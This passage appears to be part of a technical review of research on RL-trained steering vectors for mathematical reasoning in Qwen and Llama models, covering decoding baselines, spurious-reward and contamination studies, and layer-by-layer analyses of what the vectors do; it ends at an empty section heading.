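Switching the base model from sampling to greedy decoding adds 10.5 points without any training. That is 37 percent of the 28.6 points that steering adds over the sampled baseline, and 36 percent of the 29.5 points that full fine-tuning adds. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, greedy decoding raises the base score from 11.7 to 21.5, which is about 70 percent of the way to the steered model's 25.8 and two-thirds of the way to the fully trained model's 26.4.

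Sampling lowers the score so much because a long solution has many places to go wrong. Suppose that each of 1,000 sampled tokens has a 0.1 percent chance of ruining the solution. The chance of avoiding every such error is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 percent. Halving the risk per token raises that to 61 percent, even if the model's most likely next token stays the same at every position. Reinforcement learning on sampled rollouts tends to reduce this risk, since a rollout with a fatal error gets no reward and the update makes that error less likely. After training, the steered model scores about the same with sampling as with greedy decoding.

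A single vector reduces the randomness less than all 28 do together. The vector at layer 15 scored 39.2 with sampling and 43.9 with greedy decoding, slightly above the greedy score for all 28. It was the best of 28 single-vector runs, so luck probably helped. Sinii and colleagues suggest that single vectors act on the right mechanisms but cannot concentrate the next-token probabilities enough. If so, the other vectors help partly by concentrating those probabilities further.

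Decoding cannot account for the whole gain, because the steered model still leads the base model by 17.8 points when both decode greedily. The recovered gains in the group's poster are measured from greedy base scores, so they exclude the 10.5 points the base model gains just by switching to greedy decoding. Decoding also affects how closely the two methods match. The vectors recover 28.6 of the other method's 29.5-point gain (97 percent) with sampling throughout, but 17.8 of 21.2 points (84 percent) with greedy decoding throughout. Most of the extra gap comes from the two AIME sets and AMC, which have few problems, so the difference may not be stable. The same check isn't possible for the steered Llama model, because the paper's greedy scores for it are identical to the sampled ones.

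The prompt can change the baseline score as much as decoding does. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much worse on MATH-500 with the official chat template, a fixed wrapper around the question that base models have not learned to use. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B only brought the model up to the score it already got with greedy decoding and no template. In the blog post *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a prompt irrelevant to the question raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 percent over Qwen's default prompt. Sinii and colleagues found that appending "To" to each prompt added 10 to 11 points to the model's average across six benchmarks.

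Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baselines in seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning with the models' official or standardised scores. In most papers the baseline was too low, and in quite a few the trained model did worse than a properly evaluated untrained one. They attribute the discrepancies to prompts, answer extraction, sampling temperature and limits on output length, all of which researchers can fix without training.

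The measured gain from steering on MATH-500 depends on how the untrained model is prompted and decoded. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 79.8 percent with steering vectors. Without training, it scores 37.7 percent with sampling and 52.2 percent with greedy decoding in the same study, and 64.4 percent in another group's test that made it begin its response with a sentence about using Python. The gain is 42 points over the lowest baseline and roughly 15 over the highest, though the second figure is only approximate because it compares scores from two evaluation set-ups.

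### Training on random and wrong rewards

If a higher score shows that a model learned mathematics from the reward, a meaningless reward should not raise the score. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards*, the source of the Python test just mentioned. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR, the collection that Sinii and colleagues used, and varied only the rule for giving a reward of 1. The model scored 49.4 percent on MATH-500 before this training.

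| Rule for giving a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The answer is correct | +29.1 points |
| It matches the model's most common answer in 64 earlier attempts | +27.1 |
| It matches a common answer known to be wrong | +24.1 |
| A coin flip | +21.4 |
| The response contains a non-empty box | +13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin flip produced 74 percent of the gain from rewarding correct answers. On AIME 2024, the coin-flip reward added 10.2 points and the reward for correct answers added 15.3. But on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after all the models' training data ended, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other reward rules changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

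Shao and colleagues trace much of the gain to the model's habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65 percent of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. Answers with code were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for answers without it. Training with the coin-flip reward eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6 percent. Averaged over the rewards, 58 percent of the improvement came from problems on which the model switched from plain language to code. Forcing answers to open with a mention of Python improved this model's accuracy but lowered that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8 to 15.2 percent.

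Rewarding boxed answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score largely by changing how the model solved problems. When Shao and colleagues rewarded boxed answers only if they contained no Python, the gain disappeared. When they rewarded correct answers with the same restriction, the score still rose.

It is less obvious why a random reward would favor any habit, because GRPO subtracts the group average from each reward, so random rewards push every answer up and down equally on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the bias that remains to clipping, which limits how far an update can move a token's probability. With a usual setting of 20 percent, clipping blocks further pushes upward once the probability has risen more than 20 percent above its old value, but still allows pushes downward. If the probability has fallen more than 20 percent below its old value, clipping blocks only further pushes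 downward.

In an example from Wu and colleagues, a token with probability 0.85 cannot reach the upper clipping limit, because its probability would have to exceed 1.02. Only the lower limit can affect it, and that limit pushes its probability back up, so such tokens tend to become even more likely. A token with probability 0.5 can reach both of its limits, 0.4 and 0.6, and gets no one-sided push. When Shao and colleagues trained without clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, and some runs rose while others fell by chance.

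Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute part of this account. They derive bounds on the clipping effect and conclude that it provides no useful learning signal of its own. In their analysis, clipping makes the model's choices less random, which does not by itself guarantee better scores.

The results on other model families also conflict. Shao and colleagues found that rewarding random or wrong answers either had no effect on Llama and OLMo models or made them worse. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not. Chen and colleagues report gains from random rewards in Llama and in the reasoning model QwQ, but they also cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards gave no consistent gain. Rewarding correct answers improved models more reliably across families.

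The steering runs used correct answers, and Sinii and colleagues' update formula has no clipping term, so this mechanism does not directly explain their gains. The warning about Qwen still applies, because five of their seven models are from that family. Shao and colleagues first took their results as further support for the elicitation claim. In their February 2026 revision they are more cautious and write that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

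### Test problems in the pretraining data

Wu and colleagues propose a simpler explanation for the odd behavior of Qwen models, which is that the models' training data included the test questions. To check this, they gave each model the first 60 percent of a problem's text and counted how often it reproduced the rest exactly.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
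| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva-Math | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6 percent of the truncated MATH-500 problems, some of which cannot be solved from the visible text. On LiveMathBench, a newer set, it got 2 percent right. There is strong evidence that MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024 were in the pretraining data, and all three are among the six benchmarks used in the steering experiment.

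Next, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, chains of up to 20 operations on random numbers. The exact answers are long decimals that a model almost never hits, so they replaced the 0/1 reward with a graded one for an output a and a correct answer b:

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. An output of 100.2 when the answer is 100 earns a reward of about 0.90. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on 700 problems with 5 or 10 operations and tested on 300 others. Correct rewards raised its score steadily. Random rewards made training unstable with no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly ruined the model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct behaved similarly.

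Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination is the main reason random rewards work on MATH-500. Their comparison with long decimal arithmetic gives some support to this, but the two tasks differ in more than contamination, and random rewards may have fewer useful habits to strengthen in arithmetic than in competition mathematics. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it could not have done by recalling answers. Both findings would fit if the model was recalling a method or a type of problem.

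On the clean problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with correct rewards had a higher average score than the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. This bears on the elicitation claim because training seems to have done more than teach the model to choose among answers it already produced. However, 16 attempts are few, and the graded reward also gives credit for extra decimal places.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (January 2026) attributes the memorisation to particular layers of the network. Its tests treat a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A problem the model had learned to solve would also meet this criterion, so the criterion assumes much of what the study is meant to explain.

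If the steering vectors' gains came mainly from recall, they should be larger on the leaked test sets. The individual benchmark scores allow a rough check. On the leaked sets, the vectors raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores over the greedy baseline by 27.6 points on MATH-500, 17.5 on AMC and 2.2 on AIME 2024, an average of about 16. On the two sets with almost no sign of leakage, they added 14.5 points on AIME 2025 and 23.5 on Minerva-Math, an average of 19. Full fine-tuning added an average of about 20 points on the leaked sets and 17.5 on the others.

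These figures show no sign that steering depends on leaked problems. They are not conclusive, because the AIME sets are small and memorisation can also raise the untrained model's score, which leaves less room for a gain. The base score of 12.3 on Minerva-Math may also be low because of format.

### What the match between the two methods still means

Answer format, prompts and contamination affect steering vectors and full fine-tuning alike, since both start from the same base model and are tested on the same questions with the same grader. A higher baseline score shrinks both gains by the same amount and doesn't change the difference between the two methods' scores. These objections therefore don't undermine the near-match in accuracy, but a higher baseline does lower the share of full fine-tuning's gain that the vectors recover whenever the vectors score lower. Decoding is a partial exception,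 since full fine-tuning gained more from the switch to greedy decoding in the one model that allows the comparison.

Gains from answer format change what it means for a steering vector to match full training. Boxing the answer, starting a new line for each step and preferring code to prose help on almost every problem, so a vector that is the same at every token is well suited to them. The gain from these habits is also limited. Once a model boxes nearly every answer, training billions of weights cannot improve that habit further, so two very different methods will tie on that part of the score.

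That kind of tie supports the elicitation claim, because the base model could already write the correct answers that the grader marked wrong. It is much weaker evidence that a constant vector can bring out reasoning. The gain is evidence about reasoning only to the extent that it remains with a lenient grader, a good prompt, new problems and the same decoding for every model. Nobody has yet compared steering vectors with full fine-tuning under all four conditions.

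## What the vectors in the last two layers do

A steering vector has as many entries as a row of the unembedding, the matrix that turns hidden states into token logits. Researchers can therefore compare the vector with each token's row and list the tokens it most resembles, a technique called the logit lens. It works best near the end of the network, where few layers remain to transform the vector. The last two layers are also the only ones where researchers have traced in detail how a trained vector raises the score.

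### Reading the vectors as words

In their 2025 paper, Sinii and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with vectors trained in every layer on GSM8K's grade-school problems. For each layer ℓ and token v, they computed the cosine similarity

c(ℓ, v) = ⟨s(ℓ), u(v)⟩ / (‖s(ℓ)‖ · ‖u(v)‖)

Here u(v) is the token's row in the unembedding, ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The score lies between −1 and 1, and is high when the vector pushes the hidden state toward the token and negative when it pushes the hidden state away. The group took the 50 highest-scoring tokens for each vector and had OpenAI's o3 translate them and sort them into topics.

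| Layer | Topic | Some of the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Programming | tostring, ComponentFixture, .SQL |
| 2 | People and places | Antonio, Pelosi, Switzerland |
| 17 | Checking and correctness | correctness, necessity, confirmation |
| 30 | Connectives | because, therefore, however |

Sinii and colleagues interpret these topics as stages of reasoning. They suggest that layer 2 uses parallels between code and formal mathematics, and that it responds to names because GSM8K's word problems contain many of them. They think layer 17 then checks each step and layer 30 links the statements together.

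This is weak evidence, partly because of how the topics were found. o3 was asked for the main topics uniting the largest groups of tokens, which assumes such topics exist. Even a random vector has 50 nearest tokens, and some of them will look related because words with similar uses have similar rows in a model. The layer-30 list includes "Because", "because" and the Chinese word for "because". A vector close to one of these is likely to be close to the others, so they don't count as three separate findings.

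The other weakness is that the logit lens applies the unembedding directly to the layer-2 vector, although 29 more layers process the vector first in the model. Sinii and colleagues acknowledge that these layers may change the signal so much that the reading conflicts with the vector's real effect.

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, made the comparison with random vectors that the 2025 analysis lacked. They multiplied vectors from different layers of Qwen3-4B by the unembedding, applied softmax, and measured how widely the resulting probabilities p(v) spread over the vocabulary:

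H = −(1 / log V) · Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. H is 1 if all tokens are equally likely and 0 if a single token has all the probability. H averaged 0.95 for random directions and about the same for vectors from early and middle layers, whose top tokens were unrelated word fragments and symbols. From about layer 26 onward, H fell below the random level, and words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively" appeared among the top tokens.

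The vectors with readable tokens were also less effective. Cai and colleagues found that vectors steered well from early and middle layers and worse near the output. They trained their vectors to imitate a model that had been through reinforcement learning rather than training them directly on reward, so the result may not carry over exactly. But it is good reason to doubt the topics at layers 2 and 17. The connectives at layer 30 are more credible, since only one layer comes after it.

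### Training one vector at a time

In their 2026 follow-up, Sinii and colleagues tested the vectors by training a single vector at one layer, with everything else frozen, and repeating this for every layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives average accuracy on the six benchmarks. The papers number layers from 0, so the last layer is 27 in Qwen and 31 in Llama.

| Trained vectors | Qwen, sampled | Qwen, greedy | Llama, sampled | Llama, greedy |
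|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3 | 24.8 | 11.7 | 21.5 |
| First layer only | 34.6 | 37.4 | 21.1 | 23.6 |
| One middle layer (Qwen 15, Llama 9) | 39.2 | 43.9 | 24.7 | 25.5 |
| Next-to-last layer only | 37.5 | 39.6 | 20.1 | 23.1 |
| Last layer only | 29.4 | 38.7 | 14.7 | 21.6 |
| All layers | 42.9 | 42.6 | 25.8 | – |

The last cell is empty because the paper's greedy scores for that model repeat its sampled ones.

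With sampling, the best middle layers of Qwen reach about 40 percent, but no single layer matches all 28 together. The last layer's vector gives 53 percent of the all-layer gain in Qwen but only 21 percent in Llama. In Qwen, the first layer's vector has 3,584 numbers and gives 71 percent of the all-layer gain.

A layer with a low score may still have something useful to steer. Qwen's layers 23 and 24 scored only 31.4 and 33.4 with greedy decoding, compared with 37.1 for layer 22 and 40.8 for layer 25. To find the cause, Sinii and colleagues trained new vectors at successive points between the MLP of layer 24 and the MLP of layer 25. The score recovered once they added the vector after the normalisation step at the start of layer 25, because that step had limited the vector's effect.

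Vectors trained together adapt to one another, so the last layer's vector may do something different when it is trained with the full set than when it is trained alone.

### The last layer boosts an opening word

Only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after the last layer's vector. Leaving the normalisation aside for the moment, the vector changes the score of token v from z(v) = ⟨u(v), h⟩ to

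z′(v) = ⟨u(v), h + s⟩ = z(v) + δ(v), where δ(v) = ⟨u(v), s⟩

The added amount δ(v) does not depend on the hidden state h, so it is the same at every position. Softmax makes each probability proportional to the exponential of the score, and e^(z + δ) = e^z · e^δ. The new probabilities are therefore

p′(v) = p(v) · e^δ(v) / Σ_w p(w) · e^δ(w)

In other words, the vector multiplies each token's probability by a fixed factor, and the division makes the results add up to 1 again.

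Suppose a token has a probability of 5 percent and the vector adds 3 to its score, leaving all other scores unchanged. This multiplies the token's weight by e³, or about 20.1, raising it from 0.05 to about 1. The other tokens keep their combined weight of 0.95, so the token's new probability is about 1 / 1.95, or 51 percent. The same boost can change the probability by a very different amount if the token starts at another probability.

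| Probability before | Probability after adding 3 to the score |
|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.02% |
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 50% | 95% |

A constant vector can therefore have most of its effect at a few positions. A twentyfold increase in the odds of the word "To" makes little difference in the middle of an equation, where the word is almost impossible, but it can determine which opening the model writes at the start of an answer, where several are plausible.

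The model actually rescales h + s to a standard size before the unembedding. The boost is therefore smaller where the hidden vector is larger, and adding s can also sharpen or flatten the whole distribution by changing the size of the sum. As a result, the dot products are useful for ranking tokens, but they do not give the size of the boost. For example, the token that best matches Qwen's last-layer vector is "To", with a cosine of 0.37 and a dot product of 42.5. If 42.5 were the real change in score, it would multiply the probability of "To" by about 3 × 10¹⁸, and the model would write almost nothing else.

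Sinii and colleagues measured the vector's actual effect by comparing each token's probability with and without it on 256 DeepScaleR prompts. The largest increases were for "To", mostly as the first token of the answer. The pattern also appeared on 1,000 prompts from another dataset, Open-s1.

Sinii and colleagues then tested the untrained model without the vector, appending "To" to each prompt. This produced the gain of 10 to 11 points mentioned earlier, with both sampling and greedy decoding. They report that this is about three-quarters of the last-layer vector's gain. That fraction matches the table's scores for greedy decoding, where the vector adds 13.9 points, but the fraction is slightly lower for sampling, where the vector adds 15.1.

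This test is much stronger evidence than a list of similar tokens, because it replaces the vector with an easily understood change and still recovers about three quarters of the benefit. The rest has no tested explanation. Qwen's ten best-matching tokens also include "So" and "For", as well as a backslash and closing brackets, which are common in mathematical markup, so the vector may help a little with formulas or with boxing the answer.

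The word "To" probably adds ten points because it leads into a standard worked solution, such as "To solve this problem, we first need to find…", and the model conditions everything it writes afterward on that opening. *Spurious Rewards* found a similar effect when it made the same model begin with a sentence about Python. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) gives broader evidence that a few tokens can determine the outcome. Inserting a small fraction of tokens sampled from an RL-trained model into a base model's answers raised the base model's accuracy to that of the trained model. However, the gain grew steadily with the number of inserted tokens, which suggests that an opening word is usually only one of several important choices.

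For Qwen, the last-layer result directly supports the elicitation claim. A vector in this layer can change which token comes next, but not how the model processes the text it has so far. The untrained model would therefore have carried out every calculation in the solution if given the same text. Yet this vector alone gives 78 percent of the all-layer gain with greedy decoding and 53 percent with sampling. Adding the word "To", without any training, gives 56 to 62 percent of the gain with greedy decoding and 35 to 38 percent with sampling.

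The evidence from Llama is much weaker. Its last-layer vector adds 3 points with sampling and almost nothing with greedy decoding. The best-matching tokens are forms of "final" and "Step", with cosines of only 0.12 and 0.11. For comparison, the best match would be around 0.07 if the roughly 128,000 rows of Llama's unembedding pointed in random directions.

Still, the vector's effect is again concentrated at the start of the answer, where it mainly raises the probability of "Step". Adding "Step" to the prompt improved the untrained model with both decoding methods, and with greedy decoding it did better than the vector. Sinii and colleagues suggest that this is because the vector stays active after the first token. The same boost can then change which token is chosen later in the solution, wherever the boosted token is a close second.

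### The next-to-last layer works mainly through the MLP

A vector added at the next-to-last layer passes through the final layer before the unembedding. The final layer's attention and MLP can transform the vector, or it can bypass both along the residual stream. To separate these routes, Sinii and colleagues inserted the trained vector at different points in the final layer. As before, X is the layer's input, Y is the residual stream after attention, and Z is the layer's output.

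| Test | Where the vector enters | What can still transform it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal steering | X + s | Attention and the MLP |
| Skip-attention | Y + s | The MLP |
| Skip-layer | Z + s | Neither |

If the score stays the same when the vector skips a component, the vector does not need that component.

Sinii and colleagues also tested how the vector acts within attention. Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head uses three matrices called the query, key and value projections. The head compares the outputs of the query and key projections to determine how much weight each earlier token gets, then mixes the outputs of the value projection according to those weights. The researchers inserted the vector into the input of one projection in one head at a time.

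In Qwen, skip-attention kept more than half of the vector's gain. Skip-layer lowered the score, but by much less than using the last layer's own vector instead. The vector therefore acts partly by directly changing the token scores and partly through the MLP, which Sinii and colleagues consider the main contributor. The skip-attention score alone would not establish the MLP's role, because a vector inserted after attention also reaches the unembedding directly.

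The single-projection tests on query and key projections had little effect in any head, so the vector does not seem to work by changing which tokens the model attends to. Only the test on the value projection of head 1 had a larger effect, which closed the gap between skip-attention and normal steering.

At first sight this looks like a specialised head that moves information the vector needs. But the arithmetic suggests something simpler. Let a(t, j) be the weight that position t gives to position j, and let the vector add the same constant c to every value v(j). The weights sum to 1, so

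Σⱼ a(t, j) · (v(j) + c) = Σⱼ a(t, j) · v(j) + c

For example, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on values of 10 and 20 give a mixture of 13. Adding 5 to both values raises it to 18, and the increase would be 5 for any other pair of weights that sum to 1.

Head 1's total contribution from the vector s is s · W_V · W_O, where W_V is the head's value projection and W_O is its part of the output matrix. This product is the same for any input text, so head 1 only converts one fixed vector into another, which then enters the MLP. The derivation ignores the normalisation before attention, which Sinii and colleagues call a strong assumption.

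As a check, a new vector trained directly at the point after attention scored 38.8, about the same as the vector that passes through attention. This shows that a constant vector can reach about that score without acting through attention. It doesn't show that the original vector works that way, because the new one might have found a different way to reach the same score.

Sinii and colleagues also give examples of how the vector changes word choices in Qwen's answers. It raised the probability of "To" at the start of a paragraph, favored "calculations" over "solution", and promoted line breaks and the symbol that begins a Python comment. They suggest that avoiding "solution" may keep the model from ending too early, and that the line breaks and comment symbol may lead into formulas or code. The latter is consistent with Qwen's habit of writing Python while it reasons. But these are a few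 selected cases, and the group did not test the other words and symbols the way it tested "To".

The results for Llama are less clear. Skip-attention kept about 70 percent of the gain. Skip-layer scored close to the last layer's own vector, so it kept roughly a third of the gain if the two scores were about equal. On those figures, the direct push, the MLP and attention each account for about a third of the gain, assuming their effects add up.

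No single projection recovered the part that depends on attention. Sinii and colleagues then steered whole heads, first one at a time and then all except one, but no single head explained it either. They conclude that several heads work together and leave the details to future work. A new vector, inserted after attention and trained there, scored 19.9, close to the original's 20.1. The model can therefore reach about the same score without the vector passing through attention, as in Qwen.

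The single-layer scores suggest that the extra layer of processing helps more with sampling than with greedy decoding. In Qwen, the next-to-last vector beats the last one by 8.1 points with sampling but by only 0.9 with greedy decoding. In Llama, the lead shrinks from 5.4 points to 1.5.

Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from making the model's sampling less random, not from changing which token is most likely. Switching to greedy decoding adds 10.5 points to the untrained Qwen model and 9.3 with the last layer's vector, but only 2.1 with the next-to-last layer's. This is consistent with how the two vectors work. The last layer's vector favors much the same tokens everywhere, so it can do little to raise the probability of whichever token fits the context. The next-to-last layer's vector can do this because it passes through an MLP, whose response also depends on the hidden state.

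### The stronger middle-layer vectors

Sinii and colleagues do not have a comparable explanation for the middle layers, which contain the most effective vectors. In Qwen, the layer-15 vector beats the last layer's by 9.8 points with sampling and by 5.2 with greedy decoding, so greater certainty explains at most part of its lead. The middle layers matter even more in Llama, where the layer-9 vector gives 92 percent of the all-layer gain with sampling, compared with 60 percent for the next-to-last layer's. Boosting an opening word explains very little of that gain.

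The method used on the next-to-last layer is much harder to apply to earlier layers. A vector added after layer 15 of Qwen passes through 12 more layers, each with its own attention heads and MLP, and the effect of one component can depend on earlier ones. The logit lens is little help here, for the reasons given above. By the end of the network, these vectors push the model, on average, away from tokens in languages such as Chinese, Korean and Arabic. Sinii and colleagues suggest that such tokens interfere when the problem is in English. A simple test would be to block those tokens in the untrained model and measure its accuracy, but the paper does not report one.

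The group also trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between steered and unsteered activations, and gave each direction i in its dictionary, or feature, a score:

CASᵢ = (share of correct answers in which i is active) − (share of wrong answers in which i is active)

With steering at layer 17 and activations measured at layer 20, the feature with the lowest score was active about five times as often in wrong answers as in correct ones. The vector may sometimes trigger a harmful process, but the feature could just as well respond to something common in difficult problems, which the model gets wrong more often anyway. Suppressing the feature during steering and checking whether accuracy changes would help distinguish these explanations.

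## Whether vectors from different layers, runs and models point the same way

The middle-layer vectors are hard to trace through the network, but researchers can still compare their directions. If training finds a single "reasoning direction", vectors from different layers, separate runs and related models should point the same way.

These comparisons again use cosine similarity, which is 0 for vectors at right angles (orthogonal vectors). In a space as large as a model's residual stream, random vectors are nearly orthogonal. Two random vectors of 3,584 numbers typically have a cosine of about 1/√3,584, or 0.017. A cosine of 0.1 is therefore higher than expected by chance, but only 1 percent of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

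### What happens to a vector in later layers

In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, many layers give similar scores when researchers train a single vector there. An early vector could achieve this by turning, on its way through the network, into the vector that training finds at a later layer. Sinii and colleagues tested this by running the model with and without a vector s(i) at layer i and recording the change in the hidden state at a later layer ℓ:

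Δ(x) = h(ℓ, x) with s(i) − h(ℓ, x) without s(i)

Here x is one token in its context. They then computed two averages over many tokens:

consistency = average of cos(Δ(x), Δ̄)

match = average of cos(Δ(x), s(ℓ))

Δ̄ is the mean of all the changes. Consistency is high if the vector changes every token's hidden state in the same direction. The match is high if the change resembles the vector trained at layer ℓ. The table gives both for the vector at Qwen's first layer, layer 0.

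| Measured at layer | Consistency | Match with that layer's vector | Estimated match of the mean change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 7 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 14 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 26 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 27 (last) | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

The last column is the match divided by the consistency. This corrects for the scatter between tokens, assuming that a change's length is unrelated to its direction.

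The early vector does not turn into layer 20's vector as it passes through the model. At layer 1, the change it causes is nearly identical for every token, but has a cosine of only 0.31 with that layer's own vector. By layer 20, the cosine with that layer's vector is down to 0.03. Variation across tokens explains part of the decline, but even the mean change has an estimated cosine of only 0.09 with layer 20's vector.

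Neighbouring vectors agree better in the middle of Qwen. Layer 15's vector has a match of 0.55 with layer 16's, falling to 0.15 by layer 20. In the first half of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the match between neighbouring vectors is only 0.17 to 0.29.

Sinii and colleagues describe the changes as "clustered around a common direction" because the consistency in Qwen stays at about 0.3 or higher. The cluster is loose, since a consistency of 0.35 means an average cosine of only about 0.12 between two tokens' changes. This assumes that the changes have equal lengths, in which case the average cosine is the square of the consistency.

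### Agreement at the output

The vectors' effects are much more similar by the end of the network. Sinii and colleagues averaged the change that steering each layer caused in Qwen's final hidden state, then compared the averages. Every pair among layers 0 to 26 had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75, with the highest similarity within two groups, layers 0 to 17 and layers 18 to 26. The last layer's vector had a cosine similarity of only about 0.21 with the others.

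The model computes token scores from this final state, so the vectors at layers 0 to 26 have a similar average effect on the scores, even though they point in different directions where they are added. This is the study's best evidence that the vectors have something in common. The last layer's low value is consistent with its vector working more simply, by raising the score of an opening word.

The averages leave out much of what each vector does. The layer-0 vector has a consistency of 0.57 at the last layer, so about two-thirds of the squared size of a typical change lies outside the shared direction. This remainder differs from token to token and may matter more for solving problems than the shared part.

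Some of the agreement may also come from the network itself, because later layers might turn many kinds of perturbation toward the same average direction, whether or not they improve the model's performance on math. Repeating the measurement with random vectors of the same norm would show how much of the agreement comes from training.

### Orthogonal vectors at the same layer

Sinii and colleagues tested whether only one direction at a layer could produce the improvement. At layers 14 and 15, they trained one vector, then a second that had to be orthogonal to the first, and then a third orthogonal to both. Accuracy fell with each new vector. By contrast, Jacob G-W and Alexander Turner reported in a 2024 LessWrong post that they had found more than 800 orthogonal vectors that made a model write code.

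In September 2026, Cai and colleagues reported a much smaller decline. They trained eight sets of vectors one after another, with one vector per steered layer in each set. After every training step, they removed any overlap with the earlier vectors at the same layer:

v ← v − Σⱼ (⟨v, vⱼ⟩ / ‖vⱼ‖²) · vⱼ

Each set was trained and tested with the earlier sets turned off. On SciKnowEval, a test of scientific knowledge, the model scored 67.5 percent with the first set and 62.0 percent with the eighth.

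How large this 5.5-point drop is relative to the first set's gain depends on the model's score before steering, which the paper's text does not state. If that score was 35 percent, the eighth set kept 27 points of the first set's 32.5-point gain, or 83 percent. If it was 60 percent, the eighth set kept only 2 of 7.5 points, or 27 percent.

The two experiments also differ in almost every other respect.

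| | Three orthogonal vectors | Eight orthogonal sets |
|---|---|---|
| Layers steered at once | 1 | 16 |
| Training signal | Reward for correct answers | Imitation of a model trained by reinforcement learning |
| Model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
| Test | Mathematics | Science questions |
| Result | Accuracy fell each time | 67.5 for the first set, 62.0 for the eighth |

Both studies found that the first solution was the best and that later ones were worse. They differ only on how fast performance falls. Some decline is expected, because each new vector has fewer directions to choose from. Cai and colleagues prove for a simplified model that each new vector cannot do better than the one before.

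The number of steered layers could explain the different rates. With a vector at layer 15 alone, no earlier vector can reintroduce the forbidden direction there. With vectors at layers 5 to 20, the constraint is strict only at layer 5. The layer 5 vector changes as it passes through layer 6 and may recreate some of the direction forbidden there. The same can happen at every later layer.

The training signal could also matter. Imitation gives the vectors a target at every token, whereas a reward gives one number for a whole answer, so reward training may be less able to find the weaker solutions. Repeating the one-layer experiment with imitation would help separate these explanations. Model size would predict the opposite result, because Cai and colleagues found that performance fell more sharply in smaller models, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model in the table is the smallest they tested.

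An orthogonal steering vector can work without bringing out a separate ability, because orthogonal vectors can have overlapping effects on the output. Cai and colleagues give an example, restated here with two output scores. Suppose a steering vector (a, b) raises the first score by a and the second by a + b, and the goal is to raise both by 1. The vector (1, 0) achieves this. The orthogonal vector (0, 1) achieves half of the same goal, raising only the second score, which depends on both coordinates.

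Sinii and colleagues found that the change layer 9's vector produces at layer 15 has a match of only 0.18 with layer 15's own vector, yet the layer-9 vector scores within about two points of the layer-15 vector. A change far from the layer-15 vector's direction can therefore work well at layer 15. They take the poor results of their orthogonal vectors as a sign that different layers rely on different mechanisms, but the orthogonal vectors at layer 15 may have done poorly because they had to be constant, whereas the change produced by layer 9's vector varies from token to token.

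### Whether separate runs agree

All of these cosines need a reference point, such as the cosine between vectors from two runs at the same layer that differ only in their random seed. If that cosine were 0.3, a cosine of 0.3 between layers would be as much agreement as anyone could expect.

The closest evidence is from another kind of task. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) studies vectors that teach a model the hidden meaning of a codename, for example that "City 12345" stands for London. The vector is added only at the codename's last token. On a similar task with codenames for mathematical functions, five training runs with different seeds produced vectors with low cosine similarity to one another.

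An obvious vector for such tasks is the activation for the real name minus the activation for the codename. It works well in early layers, but the trained vectors had very low similarity to it. Training can therefore produce many different vectors for the same task. This variation could be smaller in the mathematics experiments, where a single vector has to help at every token of many different solutions.

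Cai and colleagues found more agreement between runs. They compared vectors distilled from fully fine-tuned teachers with vectors distilled from teachers fine-tuned with LoRA at various ranks. They also compared vectors trained on the student's own answers with vectors trained on the teacher's. In both comparisons, the first vector of one run matched the first of another, the second matched the second, and so on. Across teachers, these matches were stronger than those between vectors in different positions.

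Part of this pattern follows from the orthogonality constraint, because if the first vectors of two runs agree, the second vector of each run must be nearly orthogonal to both. Matches between later vectors are more informative, since the constraint does not force two runs to find their second or third solutions in the same order. These comparisons cover several ways of training on the same task, so they suggest that each task and layer has a reproducible direction, but they do not show that the direction is the same for every kind of reasoning.

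### Where the vectors lie

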